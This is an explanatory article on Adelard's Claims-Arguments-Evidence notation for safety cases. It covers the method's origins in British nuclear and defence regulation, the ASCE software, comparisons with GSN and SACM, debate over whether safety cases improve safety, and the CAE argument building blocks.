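# Adelard's Claims-Arguments-Evidence framework and the ASCE assurance case software

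## How Adelard came to divide safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence (1982–2004)

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a notation for setting out why a system deserves trust, most often why it is safe enough to use. Adelard, a London safety consultancy founded in 1987, developed it and sells a program, ASCE, for building cases in this form. (The security company NCC Group has owned Adelard since April 2022, according to NCC Group's *Acquisition of Adelard LLP*.) A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence is the material that supports the claim, and an argument is the explanation of why it does so. Adelard's current guide, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, gives simple examples, including the claim that system X is adequately safe during shutdown, an argument that takes the subsystems in turn, and a hardware reliability report as evidence.

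Engineers assemble these parts into a document called a safety case. In *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1995) defined it as a "documented body of evidence" with a "convincing and valid" argument that a system is adequately safe for one application in one environment. The standard is adequate safety because no system is perfectly safe. Because the case covers only one application and environment, a good case for a controller in one plant proves little about the same controller in another. Engineers use the term "assurance case" when the property may be something other than safety, such as security or reliability.

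### From rules to goals

Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) traces Britain's move from prescriptive rules to goal-based regulation back to a committee under Lord Robens, which reported in 1972. Under prescriptive rules, a firm does its duty by taking the actions the regulator specifies, such as using a type of valve or inspecting at a set interval, whereas under goal-based regulation it has to show that it has achieved a specified result. The committee held that whoever creates a risk should control it, that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open, and that precautions should be "reasonably practicable", meaning in proportion to the risk and taking cost into account.

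Much of the pressure for safety cases then came from accidents. An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. The European Community responded with a directive that required hazardous installations to produce a safety report. The British regulations that applied it came into force in 1985, according to *Our History Timeline* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator. Offshore oil stayed under older rules until the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended goal-based safety cases for offshore oil too.

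*Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2009) collects criticisms of safety rules from the Robens and Cullen reports. If a firm carries out every action the rules list and an accident still happens, the fault appears to lie with whoever wrote the rules, so responsibility shifts from the operator to the regulator. Rules are also based on past experience, which can be a poor and occasionally dangerous guide to a new technology. They reflect the best practice of the year they were written, so in time they may stop a firm from doing better.

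Rushby reports that accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change. The figure has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of everything else the industry did after Piper Alpha. It also comes from process industries, where the main safety concern is often how people run a plant. Adelard was dealing with computers, where design matters more.

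### Sizewell B and the SHIP project

Since the 1950s, British nuclear operators had written the safety cases for their reactor designs as long narratives. In the late 1970s, according to Rushby, Britain was considering switching from its own gas-cooled reactors to the American pressurised water reactor, which used computers for more of its functions, including emergency shutdown. The engineers working on the safety case found no good way to fit a computer into it, so they required an explicit argument showing how the evidence met the safety goals.

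The reactor became Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, whose pre-construction safety report dates from 1982. Bishop and Bloomfield trace Adelard's method to the public inquiry that followed, and to the part they and a colleague, P. K. D. Froome, played in the debate over the plant's computer-based protection system. They first wrote the ideas down in SHIP, a project under the European Union's environment programme. Adelard worked on it with research bodies and companies from Britain, France, Italy and Finland.

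Engineers have statistics for how often equipment such as a pump fails from wear, but software doesn't wear out, so every fault in it is a design fault. The SHIP team reasoned that methods for coping with design faults in software might therefore work for design faults in a whole plant, and that plant safety practices might help with software.

Bishop and Bloomfield's 1995 paper has four elements, one more than the name CAE suggests:

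- a claim, about a property of the system or of some subsystem
- evidence, which serves as the basis of the argument
- an argument, which links the evidence to the claim
- an inference rule, which licenses the step from one to the other.

The inference rule depends on the kind of argument. In a deterministic argument, the evidence can be a set of axioms, the rules are those of logic, and the argument is a proof. The paper's examples include showing that a communications protocol can never deadlock and that a chemical plant holds too little of two substances for an explosive mass to form. In a probabilistic argument, the evidence might be component failure rates and an assumption that the components fail independently, and the rule is a statistical calculation. A qualitative argument relies on evidence such as compliance with standards or expert judgement, and its rule is an acceptance criterion.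 Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, describe this last kind more frankly as compliance with rules that have only an indirect link to the property that matters. For example, a well-run quality system makes good software more likely, but it is weak evidence about any particular program.

By 2004 the inference rule was no longer a separate element. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra list only claims, evidence and arguments, and expect the argument to include its own justification. Other things being equal, they prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and probabilistic arguments to qualitative ones. The simpler scheme is easier to teach, but it also makes it easier to draw a link without saying what justifies it. In the same paper, they complain of software safety cases in which the link from evidence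 to claim is tenuous.

So few elements can describe a whole reactor because of how evidence is defined. In both the 1995 and the 1998 papers, evidence can be a fact, an assumption or a subclaim, which is the conclusion of a smaller argument lower down. For example, a claim might be that a protection system responds within its time limit. Part of the evidence is a subclaim that the software finishes within its share of that time. One level down, this subclaim must itself be established, and an analysis of execution times is the evidence for it. The pattern can repeat as often as necessary, and different teams can be responsible for different levels. Early in a project, a subclaim may be only a design target. Results replace the target as they arrive, and if the software turns out slower than planned, the structure shows which claims above it are at risk.

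When a safety case mixes kinds of argument, the 1995 paper calls for each argument tree to use one consistent set of inference rules, with anything passed up from below converted to match. For example, a proof that a subsystem has no design faults becomes a failure rate of zero in a probabilistic argument. Conversely, a deterministic argument might hold only if at least two feed pumps are always available. A separate calculation gives the chance that this assumption fails, and the engineer qualifies the claim to reflect it, for example as a 0.999 chance of safe operation per year.

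### The pressure vessel

For the best worked example in the SHIP paper, Bishop and Bloomfield took an existing safety case for a nuclear pressure vessel, the steel vessel that holds the reactor core, and recast it in their own terms. The example does not involve software. It uses a general model of failure in which a system starts out sound, may acquire a fault that does no immediate harm, may then enter an erroneous state in which the fault becomes apparent, and ends up either safe or dangerous. The case has to show what blocks or diverts each step.

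| Step | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sound to faulty | Cracks grow through ageing or an abnormal transient | Sound design, controlled production, quality assurance and avoidance of past problems; tests before service and inspections during it |
| Faulty to erroneous | A crack grows large enough to leak | Periodic inspection of the vessel |
| Erroneous to safe | The reactor shuts down before the vessel fails | Leak detection that triggers the shutdown |
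| Erroneous to dangerous | The vessel fails catastrophically | None; the case judges this step incredible |

The last row matters most. "Incredible" there is a technical judgement that depends on the subclaims that fast fracture cannot occur and that a vessel always leaks before it breaks. A large body of work in metallurgy and fracture mechanics supports both.

Bishop and Bloomfield point out that the case can survive an error, because periodic inspection and leak detection should each be enough to keep the reactor safe. That is true if an inspection misses a crack or a leak detector breaks. But both safeguards depend on the science being right that cracks grow slowly, and if a crack could run through the steel suddenly, neither would have time to act. This is presumably why the separate argument from field experience matters. That argument is that similar vessels have achieved the required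 reliability and that this design avoids every known flaw in earlier ones, and most of it would still hold if the fracture mechanics were wrong.

The example is a modest test of the method. It shows that claims, arguments and evidence can describe a case that other people had already made, but it doesn't show whether engineers who start with the method write better cases or catch errors they would otherwise miss.

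### A defence standard and a manual

After SHIP the work continued in QUARC, a project in the British nuclear industry's safety research programme. It also went into a military standard, Def Stan 00-55. The 1991 interim version had required mathematical verification of safety-critical software and became a focus of the British dispute over such formal methods, as *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes. The Ministry of Defence replaced it with the full standard, *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), on 1 August 1997. According to Bishop and Bloomfield's 2009 chapter, this was the first standard to require a software safety case explicitly. Adelard had drafted the safety case requirements, so this is the company's account of its own work. The standard kept proof and statistical testing but now gave suppliers some freedom in how to justify the software. It ranked deterministic evidence above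 statistical, quantitative above qualitative, and direct above indirect. The ministry declared it obsolete in April 2005 in favour of a broader standard and later decided to bring it back, as Jolliffe (2014) explains in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*.

The approach also had a commercial motive. The 1998 methodology paper opens with the computer-based protection system of the Darlington reactor in Canada. Assessing its software took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it had, and the delay to start-up cost many millions of dollars in lost income. Bishop and Bloomfield concluded that engineers should develop a safety case alongside the design. In their "design for assessment", engineers estimate the cost of justifying a design's safety before they commit to it, and prefer simple designs and familiar components partly because these are cheaper to justify.

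The Adelard Safety Case Development manual, ASCAD, appeared the same year and gathered all this into a procedure, along with nuclear research on long-term maintenance of cases, worst-case bounds for reliability, and the structure of the pressure vessel arguments. Individuals can now request the manual free of charge from Adelard's web page *ASCAD Manual*, which describes it as covering both cases for new systems and cases written after the fact. The page also adds to the 1995 definition that the system must stay safe "over its lifetime". The 2009 chapter describes ASCAD as still the only manual of its kind, though the chapter's bibliography lists one that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, issued in 2006.

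### Two legs and the doubt they leave

The field-experience argument for the pressure vessel is an example of what Adelard calls a multi-legged argument, which gives two or more separate lines of reasoning for one claim so that the claim keeps some support if one of them fails. SHIP treated this as the counterpart of building two protection systems into a plant. If the plant has diverse systems, one argument for each may be enough, but if it has only one system, the safety case needs diverse arguments.

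Engineers had to justify a figure for the probability that the software in Sizewell B's protection system would fail when called upon. They used two legs of argument, one based on indirect evidence such as the quality of the design process and the other on direct examination of the finished system. Def Stan 00-55 also paired logical proof with statistical testing. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) noted that there was still no formal theory of how much a second leg adds, and made a start on one.

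If each leg leaves 10% doubt, two legs together leave 1% (0.1 × 0.1) only if they fail independently, which Bloomfield and Littlewood think unlikely. If engineers discovered that their tests didn't represent real operating conditions, they would have reason to wonder whether they had also misunderstood the requirements when they wrote the specification on which the proof depends.

Some textbook probability gives a feel for the size of the problem. Let p be the chance that each leg misleads, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the two failures. The chance that both mislead is

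p² + ρp(1−p).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0, this gives the hoped-for 1%. With ρ = 0.3, it gives 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.037, or 3.7%, nearly four times as much. With ρ = 1, the doubt is back at 10%, so the second leg adds nothing. The formula is only an illustration, and the 0.3 is invented.

Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples are more discouraging, because they allow for two sources of doubt in each leg. The assumptions may be false (10%), and even if they are true, the statistical evidence may mislead (another 10%). A single leg then gives 81% confidence. A second leg raises this only to 85.5% if there is a 5% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, or to 89.1% if that chance is 1%. Both two-leg figures are cautious bounds, which give no extra credit when both legs are sound. Combining a proof with statistical testing gives a much higher figure, 98.1%, but that calculation again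 assumes independence.

A second leg therefore helps, but as Bloomfield and Littlewood admit, nobody can say by how much without numbers that are very hard to obtain. They also suggest that choosing the second leg to cover the known weaknesses of the first could work better than making the two independent, though each leg would then need more evidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007) extended the analysis with an idealised example in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, but two years later Bishop and Bloomfield still described this work as theoretical modelling that had not yet been proven on real cases.

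### Toulmin, GSN and the place of prose

CAE resembles a scheme the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. Toulmin thought formal logic neglected the way people argue outside mathematics. In one of his examples, Peterson is a Swede and scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, so, almost certainly, Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. Peterson's nationality is the grounds, the generalisation about Swedes is the warrant, and "almost certainly" is a qualifier on the claim. Toulmin adds backing, which supports the warrant (census figures, for example), and a rebuttal, which names circumstances in which the conclusion would fail.

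Adelard's own papers give different accounts of whether the idea came from Toulmin. In 2004, Bishop and colleagues described Toulmin's work as the basis of ASCAD, alongside their practical experience. The 2009 chapter says that Adelard developed its approach "somewhat independently". The 1995 paper supports the 2009 account, because it cites work on mathematical logic, program verification and fault trees but never mentions Toulmin. Toulmin seems to have supplied a vocabulary for something that Adelard had mostly worked out already.

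The main rival to CAE is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the 1990s. GSN has more symbols, but the core elements of the two notations closely match each other and Toulmin's. Entries marked "closest" in the table are loose matches.

| Toulmin | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim | Goal |
| Grounds | Evidence, or a subclaim | Solution, or a sub-goal |
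| Warrant | Argument | Strategy |
| Backing | Argument, in the same text as the warrant | Justification is closest |
| Qualifier | None | None |
| Rebuttal | An assumption in prose, negated, is closest | Assumption, negated, is closest |
| None | Prose attached to the claim | Context |

The empty row for the qualifier rightly bothers Rushby, because without a qualifier a reader can't tell whether a step is supposed to prove its conclusion or only make it likely. Rushby also regrets Toulmin's influence more generally. Toulmin was thinking of disputes in fields such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises, and he stopped separating an argument's form from its subject matter. Rushby argues that engineers' uncertainty about the world is no reason for them to use less rigorous logic.

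Rushby also finds that the two notations treat the reasoning step differently. GSN users often connect a goal directly to its sub-goals with no strategy in between, whereas CAE, he writes, does not allow the argument to be left out. Adelard's current guide, however, makes the argument optional where the approach is straightforward or the audience already understands it.

The main disagreement is over how to handle context and assumptions, such as what the system is for, where its boundaries lie and what everyone has taken for granted. GSN gives these their own symbols on the diagram. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) argues that safety can only be judged in context, since even a house-brick is dangerous if misused, and that free text is a poor way to record that context. Kelly reproduces a passage from a real industrial safety case with so many cross-references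 that its meaning is lost, and observes that not all engineers write clear English. If the parties to a safety case interpret its text differently, they haven't agreed on the case.

Adelard keeps context and assumptions in prose attached to the nodes. Bishop and Bloomfield explain that this material is "often rich and complicated", and that a purely graphical version would be both simplistic and verbose. In their view, reasoning can rarely be reduced to a flow chart.

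Both criticisms are fair. In Kelly's bad passage, a symbol would at least have forced the writer to say which assumption belonged to which claim. But symbols can be ambiguous too. Rushby cites work by Patrick Graydon, who found three interpretations of GSN's context symbol and warned that a mismatch between readers could have serious consequences. Context symbols make up more than a third of the diagram in the example Rushby takes from the GSN community's standard. Kelly reports that companies using GSN understood their arguments better and agreed on them faster, though this is based on their experience rather than a comparison with well-organised prose.

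GSN became the dominant notation in British defence. In both notations, an engineer could draw a tidy diagram in which the subclaims were not enough to establish the claim above them. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledged in 2009 that people normally broke claims down very informally, with little guidance on which breakdown to choose. By then Adelard had begun reviewing its collection of real cases to find which breakdowns recurred.

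## The ASCE software and the evidence that it helps (2002–2026)

A computer can find a claim that has no support and warn an author that a report behind the case has changed, but it can't judge whether a set of subclaims is enough to establish the claim above them. Adelard wrote a program to help its own consultants with safety cases and then sold it to others. *Graphical Notations, Narratives and Persuasion* (Emmet and Cleland, 2002) describes it under its first name, the Adelard Safety Case Editor. The initials ASCE now stand for Assurance and Safety Case Environment.

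The usual alternative was a word processor. Emmet and Cleland complained that the structure of the argument often got lost in a long document. Like Bishop and Bloomfield, they didn't think a diagram was enough by itself, so ASCE shows the case as a diagram in which each node opens into a document.

### One claim, from drawing to report

The protection system in the earlier example has to respond within its time limit, and its software's share of that limit is 50 milliseconds. (The details are invented, but the ASCE features are real.) The author draws a node for the software claim and links it to the response-time claim above it. ASCE gives each link a type and fills in the usual one, which here marks the software claim as a subclaim of the response-time claim. The author then adds an evidence node for the timing analysis and links it to the software claim.

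Each node has a text editor for its narrative, which can include headings, tables, images and links to other nodes. In it, the author explains what the timing analysis assumed, such as which processor the software runs on. The result, a worst case of 42 milliseconds, is in a table in another team's report. If the author retypes it, the copy may go out of date without anyone noticing. The author can instead use a Dynamic Narrative Region, a stretch of a node's text that ASCE takes from an outside source. As Emmet and Guerra (2005) describe in *Application of a Commercial Assurance Case Tool to Support Software Certification Services*, ASCE computes a checksum for the imported passage, a short code that depends on its exact content, and can later check whether the source still matches.

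Next the author runs the structure check, which lists any places where the diagram breaks the rules of the notation. Emmet and Cleland's examples are claims without support, cases with more than one top-level goal, and circular arguments, in which a claim ends up supporting itself. ASCE lets authors break these rules while they draw, so that they can sketch a half-formed argument and tidy it later. The check covers only the structure of the argument, so the claim would pass even if the author had attached an irrelevant document instead of the timing analysis.

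Months later the programmers add a feature, and the worst case in the timing report rises to 55 milliseconds. The checksums no longer match, so ASCE flags the passage. Emmet and Guerra describe an impact analysis that can find every claim relying on a given piece of evidence. Here, those are the software claim, the response-time claim and any claims that depend on them. People still have to decide whether those claims hold. Adelard says the current product shows users a summary of changes to the evidence, narrative and structure, and lets them choose which updates to approve.

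This alert is useful, but it only detects changes to the passage's text. Correcting a spelling mistake changes the checksum just as raising 42 to 55 does. If the programmers change the software but nobody repeats the timing analysis, the report stays the same and ASCE raises no alert, even though the evidence is out of date.

Finally, the author exports the case as a Word, PDF or interactive HTML report. ASCE can also bundle the case with its evidence for an audit, and its comparison tool shows a reviewer what has changed since the last version. Emmet and Cleland were surprised at first by how much their customers cared about the look of the output, but then realised that customers usually pass the report on to someone they need to persuade.

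### Schemas, plugins and versions

In the first version of ASCE, Adelard wrote the CAE notation directly into the program's code. When it came to add GSN, it put the description of each notation in a separate file called a schema. A schema specifies:

- the types of node, with their shapes and colours
- the types of link between them
- status fields, which for GSN include whether a node is complete and a risk score from 0 to 5
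- display rules, which change a node's appearance to match its status
- the rules for the structure check.

Adelard can therefore add a notation without rewriting the program. ASCE now has schemas for bow-tie diagrams, which put a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other and the safeguards in between. It also supports fault trees, which work back from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

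Engineers want to calculate with fault trees as well as draw them, and ASCE supports such operations through plugins, which are add-on programs. By 2005 Adelard had algorithms that analysed a fault tree's structure and passed information through it. Other plugins produce custom reports or connect ASCE to outside systems. In 2019 Adelard updated a connection to DOORS, IBM's database for system requirements, so that authors could insert requirements into a case and trace them back.

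Adelard released ASCE 5 in April 2020, rebuilt on Microsoft's .NET framework and with licences that a pool of users can share. Version 5.1 followed in October 2022. Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3* describes the additions, which include version 3 of the GSN standard, a new CAE schema called ASCAD 2.0, and nodes for comments and for defeaters (recorded doubts about part of a case). Adelard's datasheet, *ASCE*, lists support for splitting a GSN case into modules as a paid extra.

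In August 2024 Adelard published a programming interface that customers can use to write their own plugins and schemas, and announced it in *ASCE 5 Extensibility API is now available*. Adelard's news page lists no numbered release after 5.1, but work on the product has continued, and in late 2026 it includes a newer CAE schema, ASCAD 2.1.

### Users, rivals and a new owner

By 2002 engineers had used ASCE on military vehicles, aircraft, nuclear measurement software and military air traffic control. Some of their diagrams had several hundred nodes. Emmet and Cleland estimated the work on a whole aircraft's safety case at perhaps 50 person-years, spread over two or three years, which partly explains why customers wanted help keeping track of it.

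The Ministry of Defence has remained a customer. In March 2019 its procurement arm agreed a three-year renewal of a contract for ASCE in its air and weapons centres. The ministry's *ASCE Support* (2025) records that in July 2025 it bought support for 60 licences for £146,550, or about £2,440 per licence, including some consultation and training. It held no competition, on the grounds that only NCC Group could meet its requirements and that a change of software would create "significant and unacceptable risk to Air Safety". In a notice about the same contract that March, the ministry had said that only NCC Group had access to the source code, and that the software was for airworthiness assessments behind the safety cases of military aircraft. The contract is good evidence that military aviation depends on ASCE and that leaving it would be hard, although the ministry had a reason to stress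 the dangers of switching because it was defending a purchase without competition.

Housing is a newer market. In 2021, the housing association Clarion began working with Adelard on a safety case framework for its higher-risk buildings. After the Building Safety Act 2022 created new duties for owners of high-rise housing, another association, Gentoo, hired Adelard to help with a pilot safety case for one tower block. Adelard reported on the pilot in February 2024. One aim was to evaluate ASCE, so the pilot is better evidence of interest in the software than of adoption.

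Adelard described ASCE in 2024 as "the most widely adopted commercial software" for safety and assurance cases. When the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, reproduced the description in its list of GSN software, *Tools* (2025), it inserted the words "claims to be". The list has eight entries. ASCE's rivals include AdvoCATE, which NASA developed to automate parts of the work; NOR-STA and Socrates, which let teams work on a case together through a web browser; and gsn2x, a free program that turns a text file into a diagram. Adelard's claim may well be true, but the list doesn't confirm it because it doesn't count users. *A Survey of Tool-supported Assurance Case Assessment Techniques* doesn't confirm it either, because it covers what ten tools offer for assessing a case rather than how many people use them.

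NCC Group bought substantially all of Adelard's assets in April 2022 for £3 million, subject to adjustment, according to its *Notes to the Financial Statements* (2022). Of this, £1.0 million was cash. The rest, discounted to a present value of £1.9 million, depended on the transfer of contracts and on revenue in the following year. NCC Group wanted to combine safety and security work, particularly for industrial control systems. In June 2026 it ended a strategic review of its cyber business and decided to remain a listed company, according to its *Conclusion of the Cyber Strategic Review*.

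### Moving a case to another tool

A customer who wants to leave ASCE, or to send a case to a regulator that uses different software, needs a common file format. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes software standards, publishes one called the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). The first version dates from January 2013. The current formal version, 2.3, dates from October 2023, and a beta of 2.4 came out in September 2026, according to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026).

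Software that conforms to SACM has to import and export SACM files. OMG intends this to let tools exchange arguments written in GSN and CAE. A GSN program would translate its case into SACM, and a CAE program would translate the SACM file into its own notation. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* defines translations from GSN to SACM and back. Wei, Kelly, Dai and colleagues found in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) that there was no way to convert existing cases into SACM, and supplied translations from both notations.

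Version 2.3 of the SACM standard covers the translation from CAE only with a link to a page on Adelard's website. The draft for version 2.4, OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, gives the details. A CAE claim becomes a SACM claim, and evidence becomes an "artifact". But CAE's general-purpose node for explanations, constraints and other supporting information has no single equivalent in SACM, so whoever converts the case has to decide whether each such node is a comment, a constraint or something else. GSN doesn't correspond to SACM one-to-one either.

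A comment submitted to OMG about version 2.1 pointed out that the format had no place for each node's position or size. The argument could therefore reach the other program intact but without its layout, which people often arrange by hand to make the diagram easier to follow.

Adelard's product page doesn't list SACM import or export among ASCE's features. ASCE does store its cases in XML, a text format that other programs can read, so a customer could have a converter written to move them to other software, though someone would probably have to repair the cases afterwards. To switch, the Ministry of Defence would also need to approve the new software and retrain its staff.

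### Whether safety cases work

ASCE is worth its price only if safety cases are worth having. Some of the sharpest doubts about the evidence for safety cases come from the University of York, where GSN was developed. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins warn that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy" because very little work has tested whether safety cases do any good, despite decades of research on how to write, review and automate them.

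Habli and colleagues find a literature that favours safety cases, but it is weak. A 2017 review by Rinehart and colleagues collected seven claims in their favour, including that they organise information better than conventional methods and offer a more efficient route to certification. The review relied on published work, little of it systematic, and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Habli and colleagues consider accounts of large projects that used safety cases little more than detailed anecdotes, and they list a lack of controlled studies among the obstacles to producing better evidence.

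A safety case could also do harm. It takes money and attention that a firm could spend on other safety work. It may also encourage confirmation bias, since an engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. ASCE could plausibly increase or reduce this bias. Its traffic-light indicators, which show how far each part of a case has progressed, might encourage people to turn everything green, but its defeater nodes give reviewers somewhere to record objections.

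Habli and colleagues want to know whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and in which settings. They think this is a more useful question than whether safety cases have any effect, since every safety case at least costs money. They also want researchers to spell out, step by step, how a safety case is supposed to improve safety, so that a study can look for those steps instead of waiting for accidents.

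They sketch such a study for aircraft software, comparing three ways of justifying it: a safety case in GSN, managed in ASCE; a detailed hazard log showing that every risk is low or tolerable; and the set of documents required by DO-178C, the aviation software standard. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well engineers understood and controlled the ways software failures contribute to hazards. They would then look for a reduction in safety events caused by software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer, more rigorous argument might make very little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system but reduce such events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself.

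The five-year measure would be difficult to use because serious events are rare. Suppose the usual method leads to an average of one event in five years, and a safety case halves that rate. If events occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of five years with no event is e⁻¹, or 37%, with the usual method and e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%, with the safety case. Five years without an event would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely with the safety case. Researchers would need to study many systems or rely on the intermediate measures. The design also couldn't isolate what ASCE contributes, because only the group that uses the software writes a structured argument.

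Habli and colleagues admit that the full study would be expensive, and think it would be more practical to observe real projects closely. They also point out that hardly any safety activity has good evidence that it works, and that there are many sensible reasons to expect safety cases to help even without systematic data.

Defenders of the method accept part of the criticism. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) grant that people see traditional assurance as a brake on innovation and as often costly and slow. They propose making it more rigorous, which they expect to support innovation and allow incremental assurance. This addresses cost and speed, but not whether a safety case is a better use of the money than a hazard log. Habli and colleagues raise the possibility that too much rigour would be counterproductive, because formal notation can hinder communication between the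 people involved and hide doubts that are difficult to formalise.

The published evidence that ASCE helps comes mostly from its maker, Adelard. The company quotes a compliance manager at a high-risk industrial site who says that the software reveals weak areas and preserves knowledge when staff leave. This is some evidence, but Adelard selected the quote. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai (2022) think that assurance case tools in general still need improvement, with little or no automation for many useful operations, though they were developing NASA's rival program.

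Researchers could test the software with a much cheaper experiment than the five-year study. They could plant the same errors in two copies of a safety case, one in Word and one in ASCE, and count how many each group of reviewers found. This would test Emmet and Cleland's report that moving a written argument into ASCE often exposes weaknesses in the original, though it wouldn't show whether aircraft become safer.

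## Standard argument blocks and templates (2010–2021)

Engineers using ASCE still had little help deciding how to split a claim into subclaims. Adelard was developing a more rigorous method for the British nuclear industry, and Bishop and Bloomfield gave early results in their 2009 chapter, which appeared in a volume dated 2010.

Adelard's researchers reviewed many cases from a range of industries and found that engineers used only a few methods to divide claims. The chapter lists seven types. The examples in the table are invented.

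| Type | How the claim divides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A component into sub-components | A brake into pedal, pump and pads |
| Functional | A component into sub-functions | A controller into measuring and switching |
| Set of attributes | A property into several attributes | Dependable into safe, secure and available |
| Infinite set | A starting case, then every later one | True at start-up, and each cycle keeps it true |
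| Complete | The full set of values | Every risk in turn |
| Monotonic | Old system, then improvements | The new version only removes faults |
| Concretion | A vague statement into a precise one | "Reliable" into "fails less than once a year" |

Bishop and Bloomfield called the study informal. They didn't say how many cases it covered or how many arguments fitted none of the types, so the list is better evidence of what Adelard's consultants often saw than of what safety cases in general contain.

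The study also led to a way of checking whether the subclaims are enough to support the claim above them. If an engineer argues that a machine is safe because every part is safe, someone still has to show that the list of parts is complete and that safe parts make a safe machine. Bishop and Bloomfield called this requirement a "side-condition", and later papers call it a side-warrant or a side-claim. Bishop and Bloomfield used PVS, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to establish that the decompositions were sound, meaning that if the subclaims and the side-claim are true, the claim above them must be true.

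Authors would choose a type of decomposition and establish its side-claim for their own system, with a checklist or, in principle, a formal model. They wouldn't have to repeat the PVS proof, but that proof covers only the general pattern, so it can't show that a particular plant's list of risks is complete.

### From seven types to five blocks

In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) turned this work into a small set of standard argument steps, the CAE blocks. Most of the seven types seem to have become varieties of a single block, decomposition, while concretion kept its name. The monotonic type has no obvious successor, though an author could use substitution to carry a claim over from an old system to a new one. Calculation and evidence incorporation are new, presumably because the earlier list dealt only with splitting claims and the blocks had to cover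 the whole argument down to the evidence.

*Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* (Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield, 2015) sets out the logical form of each block. In the table, P(X) means that system X has property P, and Q(X, b) means that property Q of X has the value b.

| Block | Claim | Support | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | P(X) | P(X₁), P(X₂), …, P(Xₙ) | X consists of X₁ to Xₙ, and if they all have P, so does X |
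| Substitution | P(X) | Q(Y) | Q(Y) is equivalent to P(X) |
| Concretion | P(X) | P₁(X₁) | P₁ and X₁ are the right precise versions of P and X |
| Calculation | Q(X, b) | Q₁(X₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(Xₙ, aₙ) | b = F(a₁, …, aₙ) |
| Evidence incorporation | P(X) | Results R | None in the basic form |

The side-claim for decomposition must establish that the list of parts is complete and that the whole system is safe if each part is safe. For example, two emergency pumps might each draw 60 amps from a backup generator that can supply 100. Each pump passes its safety test when it runs alone, but in an emergency both start, the generator trips and neither pump runs. The list of parts is complete, but the second condition fails because the pumps together draw more current than the generator can supply.

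That second half is the inference the author wants to make, so the step is valid almost by definition. The only difficulty is showing that the side-claim is true. The author has to write the inference down, so a reviewer can challenge it.

Substitution covers arguments from a model or a similar product to the real system. The claim about the model or product only has to imply the claim about the real system; the two needn't be equivalent. For example, the claim that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes implies that it can carry 30, but not the reverse.

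### A shutdown system, step by step

In an invented example, the case for a reactor's shutdown system starts with the claim that the system is fast enough. No test can confirm this until someone defines "fast enough", so the author uses concretion to replace it with the claim that the system responds within 100 milliseconds. The side-claim that 100 milliseconds is fast enough for this reactor requires an analysis of how quickly the core could overheat. If that analysis is wrong, the reactor could be unsafe even if the rest of the argument is sound.

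The author then uses the calculation block. The sensor unit takes at most 30 milliseconds, the software 50 and the mechanism that releases the control rods 20, for a total of at most 100. The function F is addition, and the side-claim is that the total response time is the sum of these three delays. Evidence incorporation then attaches a set of test results to each of the three subclaims. The author can stop splitting claims here because the results support each subclaim directly.

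Now suppose the sensor unit's filtering program shares a processor with the shutdown software. Engineers tested each program alone and measured 30 and 50 milliseconds of processor time. But in service, the filter interrupts the shutdown software for 30 milliseconds to process a new reading, and the response takes 30 + 50 + 30 + 20 = 130 milliseconds. The measured times and the arithmetic are still correct, but the claim above is false because the side-claim is false.

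An author who has to justify adding the delays has a reason to ask what else runs on the processor. The author may also notice the problem when using the full form of the block, because every claim in it also names an environment and a configuration, and a test of the software alone doesn't use the reactor's configuration.

### One argument per claim

Netkachova and colleagues also give rules for joining blocks together, which they call the CAE normal form:

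- A claim connects only to arguments, never directly to another claim or to evidence.
- An argument connects only to claims and evidence, and supports only one claim.
- Every argument has at least one subclaim or piece of evidence beneath it.
- Only one argument supports each claim.
- Evidence is at the bottom of the case, with nothing beneath it.
- A claim or piece of evidence may support more than one argument.

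These rules are stricter than Adelard's current guide, which lets authors leave out an obvious argument. They also seem to forbid a multi-legged argument, in which separate lines of reasoning support the same claim.

An author can follow the rules by making both legs subclaims of a single argument. But decomposition requires every subclaim to be true, so the claim would lose its support if either leg failed.

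Calculation works better because the author states how much confidence each leg gives, and F combines the two figures. The side-claim would have to justify F and the chance that both legs fail together, which Bloomfield and Littlewood found hard to obtain.

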